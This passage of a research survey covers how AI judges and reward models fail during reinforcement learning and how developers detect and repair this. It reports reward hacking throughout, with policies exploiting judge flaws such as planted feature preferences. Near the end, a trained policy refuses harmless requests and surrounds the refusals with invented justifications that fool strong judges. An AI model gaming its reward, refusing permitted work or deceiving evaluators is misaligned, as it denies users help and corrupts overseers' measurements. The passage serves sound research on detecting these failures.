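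An average can hide a loss on one kind of question. The policies that Yue and Vance trained with strict judges refused most questions about the capitals of former states, and ten such questions would have been enough to reveal the problem. Smaller losses are harder to find and to explain. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5B Qwen policy on competition mathematics and sorted the test questions into five groups by difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while the other four groups lost between 0.9 and 2.3 points. A sample of 200 labels would put 40 in each group, with a standard error of up to 8 points, which is too large to detect such losses. The reward in this run came from an answer key, so a loss on harder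 questions doesn't prove that a judge caused it.

### Stretching the labels with the judge's verdicts

The judge has usually scored thousands of outputs that nobody has labeled. Those verdicts can supplement the gold labels if the developer knows the judge's error rates. Rearranging the earlier formula for the acceptance rate gives the policy's accuracy:

a = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

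Suppose labels from early in training gave a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the judge now accepts 84% of outputs. The formula puts the policy's accuracy at 90%. But if the FPR has since risen to 0.6, the true accuracy is 80%. Outdated error rates make a failing judge look like an improving policy, so the labeled outputs have to come from the current checkpoint.

With few current labels, the error rates are themselves uncertain. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate accuracy, TPR and FPR together by finding the combination that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. They also keep TPR and FPR within bounds computed from the labeled sample. If the judge accepted 12 of 40 wrong answers, for instance, its FPR would have to lie between about 0.23 and 0.39. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, this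 method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without bounds. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately brought the reduction to about 30%, which lowers the typical error by only 16%. If the bounds exclude the true rates, the estimate is biased. In the paper's analysis of the simplest case, where the developer fixes both rates in advance, more data doesn't remove that bias.

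Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what such corrections can save. A common method averages the judge's verdicts over the unlabeled outputs, then adjusts the result by the average difference between gold label and verdict in the labeled sample. With unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, n gold labels become worth

n / (1 − MCC²)

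labels. An MCC of 0.58, like that of the imaginary judge with eight answers, makes 200 labels worth 300. If the MCC declines during training, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the saving shrinks too.

The main theorem in Dorner and colleagues' paper shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, MCC² can't exceed one half, so its verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose the policy and the judge are each right 80% of the time. The most useful judge with that accuracy never accepts a wrong answer but rejects a quarter of the right ones. With its verdicts, 200 labels give as precise an estimate as 320 labels would alone, and the standard error falls from 2.8 points to 2.2. In the paper's experiments, the verdicts more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

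A judge that agrees closely with gold labels can still pick the wrong checkpoint. With 90% agreement, it can overstate accuracy by 10 points at one checkpoint and understate it by 10 at another, so it may misrank checkpoints that are almost 20 points apart. The ranking can even reverse if the judge grades against its own answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the policy already gets right everything the judge gets right. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the judge, so more accurate checkpoints score lower.

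### Signs that need no labels

One possible sign is that the judge accepts nearly everything, so the rewards stop varying. In Wang's study, the 3B Qwen judge's acceptance rate for the 0.5B policy's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps. If accept-or-reject verdicts had been the reward, and every answer had been equally likely to be accepted, the share of eight-answer groups with no rejections would have grown from about 1% to 47%. But rewards also stop varying when the policy has mastered its prompts, so the sign can be a false alarm. It can also come too late. Kenton and colleagues' policy was already losing accuracy while its reward was still rising. In Wang's study, the 7B judge was accepting about half of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers in training by step 150, but it still rejected about a fifth of the policy's held-out answers.

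Shorter written evaluations from the judge aren't a specific sign that training has passed its competence either. They accompanied the decline in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, but the weakened judge's responses became shorter in every set-up they tried. In one of these, which added a critic and a rebuttal, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the full-strength judge and a critic. A judge may also write less because the policy's solutions have become cleaner.

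A second judge that plays no part in the reward gives a more direct check. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used two such reference judges to monitor safety training with Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They measured how many harmful responses Jev confidently passed as safe, both as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose training reduces the harmful responses per hundred from 40 to 10, and the number of those that Jev passes from 8 to 4. The first measure then rises from 20% to 40%, while the second falls from 8% to 4%.

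When the reward was Jev's probability, misses per prompt fell in all 11 runs according to the main reference judge, though misses made up a larger share of the remaining harm in most of them. When the reward was that probability rounded to a yes or no, misses per prompt rose in both runs. A developer who watched only the share would have raised a false alarm in many runs.

A reference judge also makes mistakes. Human annotators checked a sample of responses from late in training that Jev passed and the reference judge flagged. They found only 13.3% of them harmful, so most of the flags were false. The monitor also misses whatever both judges overlook. Other language models, including frontier ones, caught at most one of the ten responses that the annotators found harmful.

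A second judge may help most when the training judge is weak. Wang gave a 3B Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers from the runs with the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled it, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18, so comparing the two judges would have exposed the problem. Answers from the runs with the 3B and 7B Qwen judges fooled it more, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36.

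Ackermann and colleagues found that a rising gradient norm can be a sign that training has passed the judge's competence. The gradient norm measures how steeply the reward rises when the policy's parameters change in the direction that raises it fastest. They trained a 0.5B policy on GSM8K with a 1.5B judge that could see the right answer. Without any penalty on the updates, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, because the policy had learned formatting tricks that confused the judge. The gradient norm began to climb as this happened.

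Their explanation is that a judge's mistakes often form narrow peaks in the reward. If two nearly identical answers get very different rewards, but their true quality can differ only slightly, at least one of the rewards must be wrong. Take pairs of similar answers whose rewards differ by more than K, while their true quality differs by at most some smaller amount D. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward's excess loss in predicting preferences is at least

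2[σ(K) − σ(D)]² × (the share of such pairs)

where σ is again the logistic function. On a narrow peak, small changes in the policy's parameters also change the reward a lot. The full argument assumes that outputs vary smoothly, which text doesn't, so the experiments carry most of the weight. When the researchers penalized large gradient norms, final accuracy averaged 41% instead of 21%, which suggests that the link is more than a coincidence.

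A high gradient norm can also be a sign of healthy learning. In a summarization experiment, the researchers periodically reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. After each reset, the norm jumped as the reward rose quickly, and then the norm fell again. The researchers also warn that the norm would stay low if a judge rewarded a broad region of wrong answers. A saturated judge is an extreme case because it gives every answer the same reward, which produces no gradient. The norm may therefore rise while the policy is learning to fool the judge and fall once it has succeeded.

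### Dating the onset from training logs

These signs are hard to evaluate because in an ordinary run nobody knows when the judge began to fail. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed where that point can be identified. One judge scores each output against a rubric to give the clean score. To plant a preference, a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 when the output contains one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total.

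The onset is the first step at which two smoothed measures both reach a threshold. One is the average difference between the total and the clean score, and the other is the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the favored feature. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, used the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the range of the others. Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks the spread of the shortcut rather than the peak of quality. The clean score is also only an AI judge's estimate of quality.

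Six of the eight runs showed hacking. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good output contains the favored feature, divided by the same odds for a poor output, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good outputs than in poor ones.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Reference onset (range) | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
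| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Following instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

On both tasks, the policy exploited the judge's preference for a feature sooner when that feature was more common in good outputs. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work it accompanies. If so, the flaws in the judge that a policy exploits first are the hardest to tell apart from real improvement.

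The best detector was an AI agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores. It compared early and late checkpoints, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents given the same logs. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. A gradual change in style is hard to notice without looking back at earlier outputs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. Each run also used a judge with a single planted flaw, whereas real judges have many.

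### Predicting the failure before training

A judge's agreement with trusted labels on a benchmark is a poor guide to whether it will fail in training, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also found. Wang looked for a better predictor among eight measures that a developer could compute before training. On the first eight pairings of policy and judge, the most promising was the calibration slope, which is how steeply the chance that an answer is right rises with the judge's score. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

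Wang then fixed the prediction formulas and applied them to three new judges before training against those judges. AUC put the judges in the right order, while the calibration slope got one of the three pairs wrong. The average error was 0.095 for AUC and 0.188 for the slope. The test was inconclusive, since a random guess orders three judges correctly one time in six. It does illustrate that when the best of eight candidates is chosen on eight pairings, much of the winner's lead may be luck.

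Wang's measures describe how a judge scores a policy's answers in general. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which particular flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = propensity × FPR

where the propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of responses earns about 1.2.

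The researchers studied 14 known response patterns that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept, even when given the reference answer. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on its false positive rate. Before training, the researchers measured each judge's false positive rate on 471 problems and how often each policy produced the patterns in 4,000 samples. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, including three control runs with nothing planted.

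The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. False-positive rate (FPR) alone predicted the right pattern in 6 of those runs, and propensity alone in 2. Six smaller tests used only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the other two measures predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In the main runs, exploitation began after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before it began.

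Every case occurred on hard prompts, which the starting policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy prompts, which it solved five to seven times, even when a pattern's exposure was high. GRPO's scaling of the advantage explains much of this. On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses, so an accepted exploit was one of few accepted responses in its group and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy prompts also came from different mixes of sources, which may have contributed.

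In principle, exposure applies to any error, but a developer can calculate it only for patterns already listed. The fluent mistakes in Wang's study and the persuasive habits in Kenton and colleagues' study would be harder to list in advance. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four two-pattern tests where the pattern exploited first had the lower FPR, the other pattern later replaced it.

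Lyu and colleagues also tested the effect of blocking a flaw in four more runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% at which it accepted the policy's responses in general, so training did little to reinforce the pattern. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, but this delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

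## Retraining the judge between rounds

Blocking one known flaw gains a developer little time. A more general remedy is to collect new verdicts on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them. How much this helps depends on who gives the verdicts.

### A stale reward model or an outgrown labeler

When a reward model stands between the judge and the policy, its error on any output has two parts:

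reward − true quality = (reward − judge's score) + (judge's score − true quality)

The first part of the error is the reward model's failure to copy the judge. It grows as the reward model becomes outdated, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to a further cause. Training favors outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so the later outputs are not a random sample of unfamiliar text. New verdicts from the judge on current outputs reduce this part of the error.

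They do nothing for the second part and can do harm. Suppose a policy learns to skip the hard step of a proof and the judge doesn't notice. The stale reward model may have neither rewarded nor penalized the trick, but the retrained one learns to reward it.

The table gives invented figures for the two faults, both measured on the policy's current outputs.

| | Reward model agrees with judge | Judge agrees with gold labels | Effect of new labels from the same judge |
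|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 85% | Little needed |
| Stale reward model | 60% | 85% | Repairs the fault |
| Outgrown labeler | 90% | 60% | Copies the fault |

A developer can detect a stale reward model without gold labels by having the judge rate a few hundred current outputs and comparing its verdicts with the reward model's. Gold labels are needed to detect whether the model being trained has outgrown the judge. Both faults can occur together, in which case retraining fixes only the staleness.

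The failures that Kenton and colleagues and Wang observed were entirely of the second kind, since their judges scored every output directly.

A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, suggests why the two faults need different remedies. Reward models, especially those that output only a score, often get worse when the questions become harder or the reasoning takes a new format. Examples of the new material can help. But the accuracy of judges that write out an assessment closely tracks the underlying model's reasoning ability, at least in mathematics and coding. Retraining the judge on more of its own verdicts doesn't raise that ability.

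### A formula for several rounds

The classic estimate of what retraining can achieve comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained a policy against each proxy. The large model's score, which they call the gold reward, rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

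gold reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and log is the natural logarithm. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 0.74 when d is about 7.4, falls to 0.70 when d is 10, and returns to zero when d is about 20.

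Now suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. Each stage has length d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up k stages gives

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With d = 10, one round gives about 0.70. Four rounds of length 2.5 each add about 0.52, for a total of about 2.08. The difference, 1.39, is the term β × d × log k.

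Retraining doesn't help with ordinary noise in the reward. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, only half a point of quality. A new reward model that is no more accurate has just as much noise. Gao and colleagues count this loss as part of α, which doesn't change with the number of rounds.

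The researchers derived the formula for several rounds from their single-round results, without running the additional rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The formula has to fail eventually, because the predicted reward grows without limit as the number of rounds, k, increases, and the researchers expected their law to break down at very short distances. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A developer who spreads a fixed number of labels over many rounds, and trains each reward model only on the latest batch, could therefore end up with a series of useless reward models.

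The most important assumption is that the gold source supplies the labels in every round. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the "gold reward" in the formula is that judge's own score. Four rounds would then raise the judge's score from 0.70 to 2.08, but true quality might rise or fall.

In the same experiments, the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence, but it agrees with Wang's finding that the judge's quality matters more than its lead over the policy.

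### Four rounds with a trusted labeler

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the retraining rounds that Gao and colleagues had only calculated. Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small open model, and most of their reward models had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the 7B model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setup.

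In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a d of about 14) and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at such distances, however the researchers combined labels from different rounds. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most set-ups gained little after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. When the researchers compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores instead of their averages, they found that the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

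The best results came from training each reward model on all the labels collected so far. By the fourth round there were four times as many labels as in the first, so some of the improvement came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. Labeling current outputs therefore helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

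The researchers also had to choose where the policy restarts in each round, and they compared three options:

- The policy returns to the original supervised model. This was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's training.
- The policy continues from where it stopped. Runs of this kind overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.
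- The policy restarts from a point between its previous start and its previous end, found by averaging the two sets of parameters. These runs improved steadily but didn't catch up with the first option, and seeds that had overoptimized badly stayed bad.

This counts against a simple reading of the formula for k rounds. Its stages add up only if each stage begins where the last ended, and that option failed. The option that worked starts every round at a distance of zero, so its gains come from better reward models. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, considerably improved the averaging option, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might overtake the first option with more rounds.

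Since the 7B model's scores defined quality, its labels could not be wrong and the policy could not surpass it. The experiment shows that retraining repairs most of the damage from staleness, but it did not test the effect of four rounds of labels from a fallible judge.

### Training judge and policy together

A policy can exploit a judge's errors extensively within one round. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore updated the reward model at every training step. They used mathematics problems and gave the reward model the reference answer with each solution it scored. At each step, the policy first generated 16 solutions per problem and trained on the reward model's scores with GRPO. The reward model then trained on a pair of solutions per problem, one correct and one incorrect.

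The right solution in each pair came from the policy's current solutions. The researchers found it with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of correct solutions because it often failed to find answers in unusual formats. It is therefore too strict to be an ideal reward but good at picking out correct examples. To make the wrong solution, an assistant model rewrote the right one to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirmed that the answer was wrong.

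The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With a fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 as its reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updates prevented the collapse but barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test of answer-checking, which stayed close to 89.7% during training.

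The reward model's training pairs never included the policy's own wrong solutions, so the reward model didn't learn from examples of the exploits. The updates may have worked anyway because of how the pairs were built. A right solution and its altered copy share most of their wording, so the reward model can't distinguish them by style and has to rely on the answer.

The new information in this method comes from the answer key. This limits what the method demonstrates, because a developer with an answer key could use Math-Verify alone and lose only half a point. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tools like Math-Verify.

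In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained the reward model without outside labels. They alternated between two steps. First, the reward model ranked the policy's responses and the policy trained on the rankings with DPO. Then the new policy and the old one each answered a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model trained to prefer the new policy's answers.

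The labels in the second step rest on the assumption that training improved the policy. If the new answer is better in 70% of the pairs, 70% of the labels are right. But if the policy has begun to exploit the reward model and only 40% of its new answers are better, most of the labels are wrong and the reward model learns to reward the exploit. Shi and colleagues added three safeguards. They kept the policy checkpoint with the highest win rate over its predecessor, stopped if that rate was below 60%, and dropped pairs in which the old answer scored much higher. All three depend on the existing reward model's scores, so they would probably have let the bad labels through in a run like Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where the reward rose while accuracy fell.

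The assumption seems to have held in the short training run they tried. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 23.1% to 54.1% in two updates, with one update of the reward model in between. With a fixed reward model, the policy reached 47.2% after three updates, using more prompts. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the responses that different reward models picked as best from the trained policy's outputs. The twice-updated reward model's pick beat the original reward model's pick 67% of the time and lost 12% of the time.

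On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, and the changes in the other three categories canceled out. Shi and colleagues limited drift by starting each update from the original reward model and mixing in some of its original rankings. They still warn that the policy may overoptimize if the rounds continue without limit.

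### Adversarial training

Another approach trains the policy and the reward model against each other. The policy searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model trains to lower the scores of outputs that don't deserve them. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe one such method, APO, in which the two models take turns and the reward model adapts to the policy's outputs without new human labels at every step. They recommend this kind of adversarial training because a reward model and a policy that merely adapt to each other can settle on the same shortcuts.

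A contest finds the outputs most worth checking, but developers need another way to tell which of them are bad. If the reward model marks down everything the policy writes, it penalizes real improvements along with exploits. One solution is to treat a fixed set of trusted responses as better than anything the policy produces. This needs no new labels, but it becomes wrong once the policy writes better responses than the trusted ones, which is when a developer would most need help.

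A contest can instead direct outside checks to likely failures. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a method called RLAC, in which a critic proposes ways an output has probably failed and an external verifier checks them. The new information comes from the verifier, and the critic narrows what the verifier has to check. The paper's own method is for tasks with no such verifier, and it trains a critic to find weaknesses that the policy can then fix. An AI judge decides whether each weakness was real and whether the revision helped, so the critic's training can be no more reliable than the judge's decisions.

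Critics trained alongside the policy appear to keep up with it. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), an agent attempted each task a second time, either with a critique of its first attempt or without one. Critiques always raised the reward more than retrying without one, and their relative advantage was greatest late in training. This is evidence that the critic didn't become stale, but it doesn't test the reward that defines success.

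### Rubrics that change with the policy

Another option is to update the rubric the judge applies and leave the judge itself unchanged. A rubric needs new criteria, for instance, once nearly every output meets the existing ones. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains agents to predict court judgments, addresses this by alternating between training the policy on fixed criteria and revising the criteria to cover new strategies and failures in the policy's outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model on stored pairs of outputs where the reward had failed, while a frozen judge applies the rubrics it writes.

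A new rubric can help even if the judge never changes, because a judge may answer a specific question well even when its overall verdict is nearly useless. GPT-6 Luna did this with explanations of denied requests. But the rubric writer needs some way to learn which criteria are good, and knowing that a criterion separates outputs isn't enough.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, shows why. One model reads several responses from the current policy and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A second, frozen model applies them, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, the rubric writer earns

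v × (1 − v)

for that criterion, averaged over the rubric by weight. With eight responses, a criterion that four of them meet earns 0.25, one that seven meet earns about 0.11, and one that all eight meet earns nothing. This pushes the writer toward criteria that divide the responses. But "cites a source" and "cites no source" divide them equally well and earn the same amount, while one reverses the ranking that the other produces. The writer could also earn the full amount with a criterion about something trivial, such as whether a response begins with a greeting.

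The researchers therefore added ranked anchors, which are sets of responses to the same prompts in a known order of quality. The writer never sees the anchors. It writes a rubric for the policy's current responses, the frozen model scores the anchors with that rubric, and the writer gets a higher reward the more closely the scores match the known order. The anchors provide the outside information about quality, but only for the range of quality they span. If the policy's responses become better than the best anchor, a rubric can rank all the anchors correctly and still rank the policy's responses badly.

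With 8B models, the method trained better policies than a 70B reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235B model did. Tencent uses a model trained this way to write all the AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In tests on live traffic, it increased search volume, time spent and positive user behavior compared with the previous model. No judge in training could inflate these results, but they measure whether people use the answers, so a wrong answer that sounds convincing could also do well.

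Removing the anchors may be possible. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a rubric writer together on medical questions, updating both at every step. In the main version, the rubric writer is rewarded for criteria that spread out the policy's scores, differ from one another, resemble a reference rubric, and help the policy improve its answers as measured by that reference. A second version, which they call fully self-supervised, drops the reference rubrics. Instead, the policy revises its answer to fit the new rubric, and the rubric writer's reward is the resulting rise in score under that same rubric.

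That reward can favor criteria that are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Suppose half the answers end with a summary. The criterion "ends with a summary" divides the answers perfectly, and a revision can meet it by adding two sentences, so the criterion gets a high reward on both counts whether or not summaries make medical answers better.

Ding and colleagues report meaningful gains from the self-supervised version. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than the 4B and 8B policies, decided whether each answer met each criterion, both in training and in the evaluation. The policies had also begun by imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1. The method was self-supervised only in that no one supplied rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show what two equally weak models could teach each other.

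When an agent carries out a long task, the outcome is sometimes observable, which provides another source of outside information. In *ARCO* (2026), an evaluator writes a rubric and scores each step an agent takes, and its training forces the step scores to add up to the observed outcome. The evaluator and the agent learn from the same attempts, so the evaluator is trained on new kinds of failure as they arise. The constraint fixes only the total, so a useless step in a successful attempt can still earn some credit. The researchers also had to keep the evaluator's language close to that of its starting version, because it could otherwise have met the constraint with rubrics made of meaningless text.

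### Learning to judge without outside labels

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, tested directly whether a judge can become reliable without outside labels on its judging. Working at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, they trained a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both policy and judge. Its training mixed three kinds of data. On mathematics and coding problems, a program checked the answers. On open-ended instructions, the model wrote eight responses and scored them itself. On preference data, it scored responses whose correct ranking was known, and its reward was Kendall's τ:

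τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four responses form six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order earns 4/6, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the researchers left out the open-ended instructions so that the model could learn to judge before it relied on its own scores.

They then removed one kind of data at a time and measured the model's judging on RewardBench.

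| Training data | Average score | Difficult chat responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original base model) | 57.2 | 46.6 |
| Checkable problems, self-scored instructions | 62.4 | 48.9 |
| Known rankings, self-scored instructions | 84.7 | 71.7 |
| Known rankings, checkable problems | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Separate reward model, known rankings only | 83.6 | 63.8 |

Without the known rankings, the model remained a poor judge, doing about as well as guessing on difficult chat responses. Lu and colleagues conclude that purely self-generated rewards can't produce a reliable internal judge, at least when training starts from a base model. The model in that test did get correct rewards on mathematics and coding problems, but its judging received no outside correction. Learning to solve checkable problems did very little to make up for that.

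Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that human preference data is a strict prerequisite, but a result from one 7B base model can't establish that. A model that has already learned to follow instructions may start out as a usable judge. Still, the self-judging loops of Yuan, Wu and their colleagues are consistent with the claim, since most of their improvement in judging came from human-filtered examples or didn't last.

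It is less clear that training the judge along with the policy improved the policy. The combined model won 44.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 42.2% for a policy trained with the separate reward model, and averaged 35.7% on mathematics, against 32.7%. But the combined model was also trained on the preference data and the other policy was not, so the extra data could explain the difference. The models with the best judging scores were never trained on their own scores.

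Only some of the known rankings came from humans. The researchers combined five public datasets, and GPT-4 produced the rankings in at least two of them, UltraFeedback and Nectar. This 7B judge therefore stayed reliable partly because of a much stronger model's judgments.

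## Bringing in a stronger judge or more reasoning

If a judge needs outside labels to stay reliable, a stronger model is the most convenient source. The stronger model can train the judge, replace it, or take over only the cases that are hard for the judge. A developer can also let the judge reason before it scores, which takes more computation but needs no second model.

### Training small judges to imitate a large one

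A team at Meta and Yale trained judges this way in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold-standard judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, covering a wide range of requests, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. These small judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals during training, GPT-OSS-120B rated the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests, but these ratings were not used as rewards.

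Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. Others reasoned first, which they learned to do in two stages. The first stage was distillation, in which a judge learned to reproduce the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written before each score, as well as the score. In the second stage, the judge practiced scoring with GRPO and earned

1 − (error)² / 81

where the error is the distance between its score and GPT-OSS-120B's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score that was off by 3 still earned 0.89. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format.

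All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the judge's top score of 9, while their ratings from GPT-OSS-120B peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally raised the peak, but neither a KL penalty nor the 14B judge, which was larger than any of the policies, prevented the fall.

By these ratings alone, reasoning solved the problem for the 4B and 8B judges. The ratings climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and had not collapsed when training ended at about 1,200 steps. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the ratings did fall, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

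The researchers then inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests and surrounded each refusal with invented material that made refusing look like the right response. GPT-OSS-120B rated such outputs highly. The judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, because similar tricks had turned up in preliminary runs, and adding rules aimed at this trick didn't help.

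The trick also fooled a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing half of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did less well. But another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, learned different deceptive additions and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

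### What distillation and longer reasoning contributed

The researchers varied how the judges learned to reason and how long they reasoned. The table shows what happened in training alongside the judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 fixed test responses, scored so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
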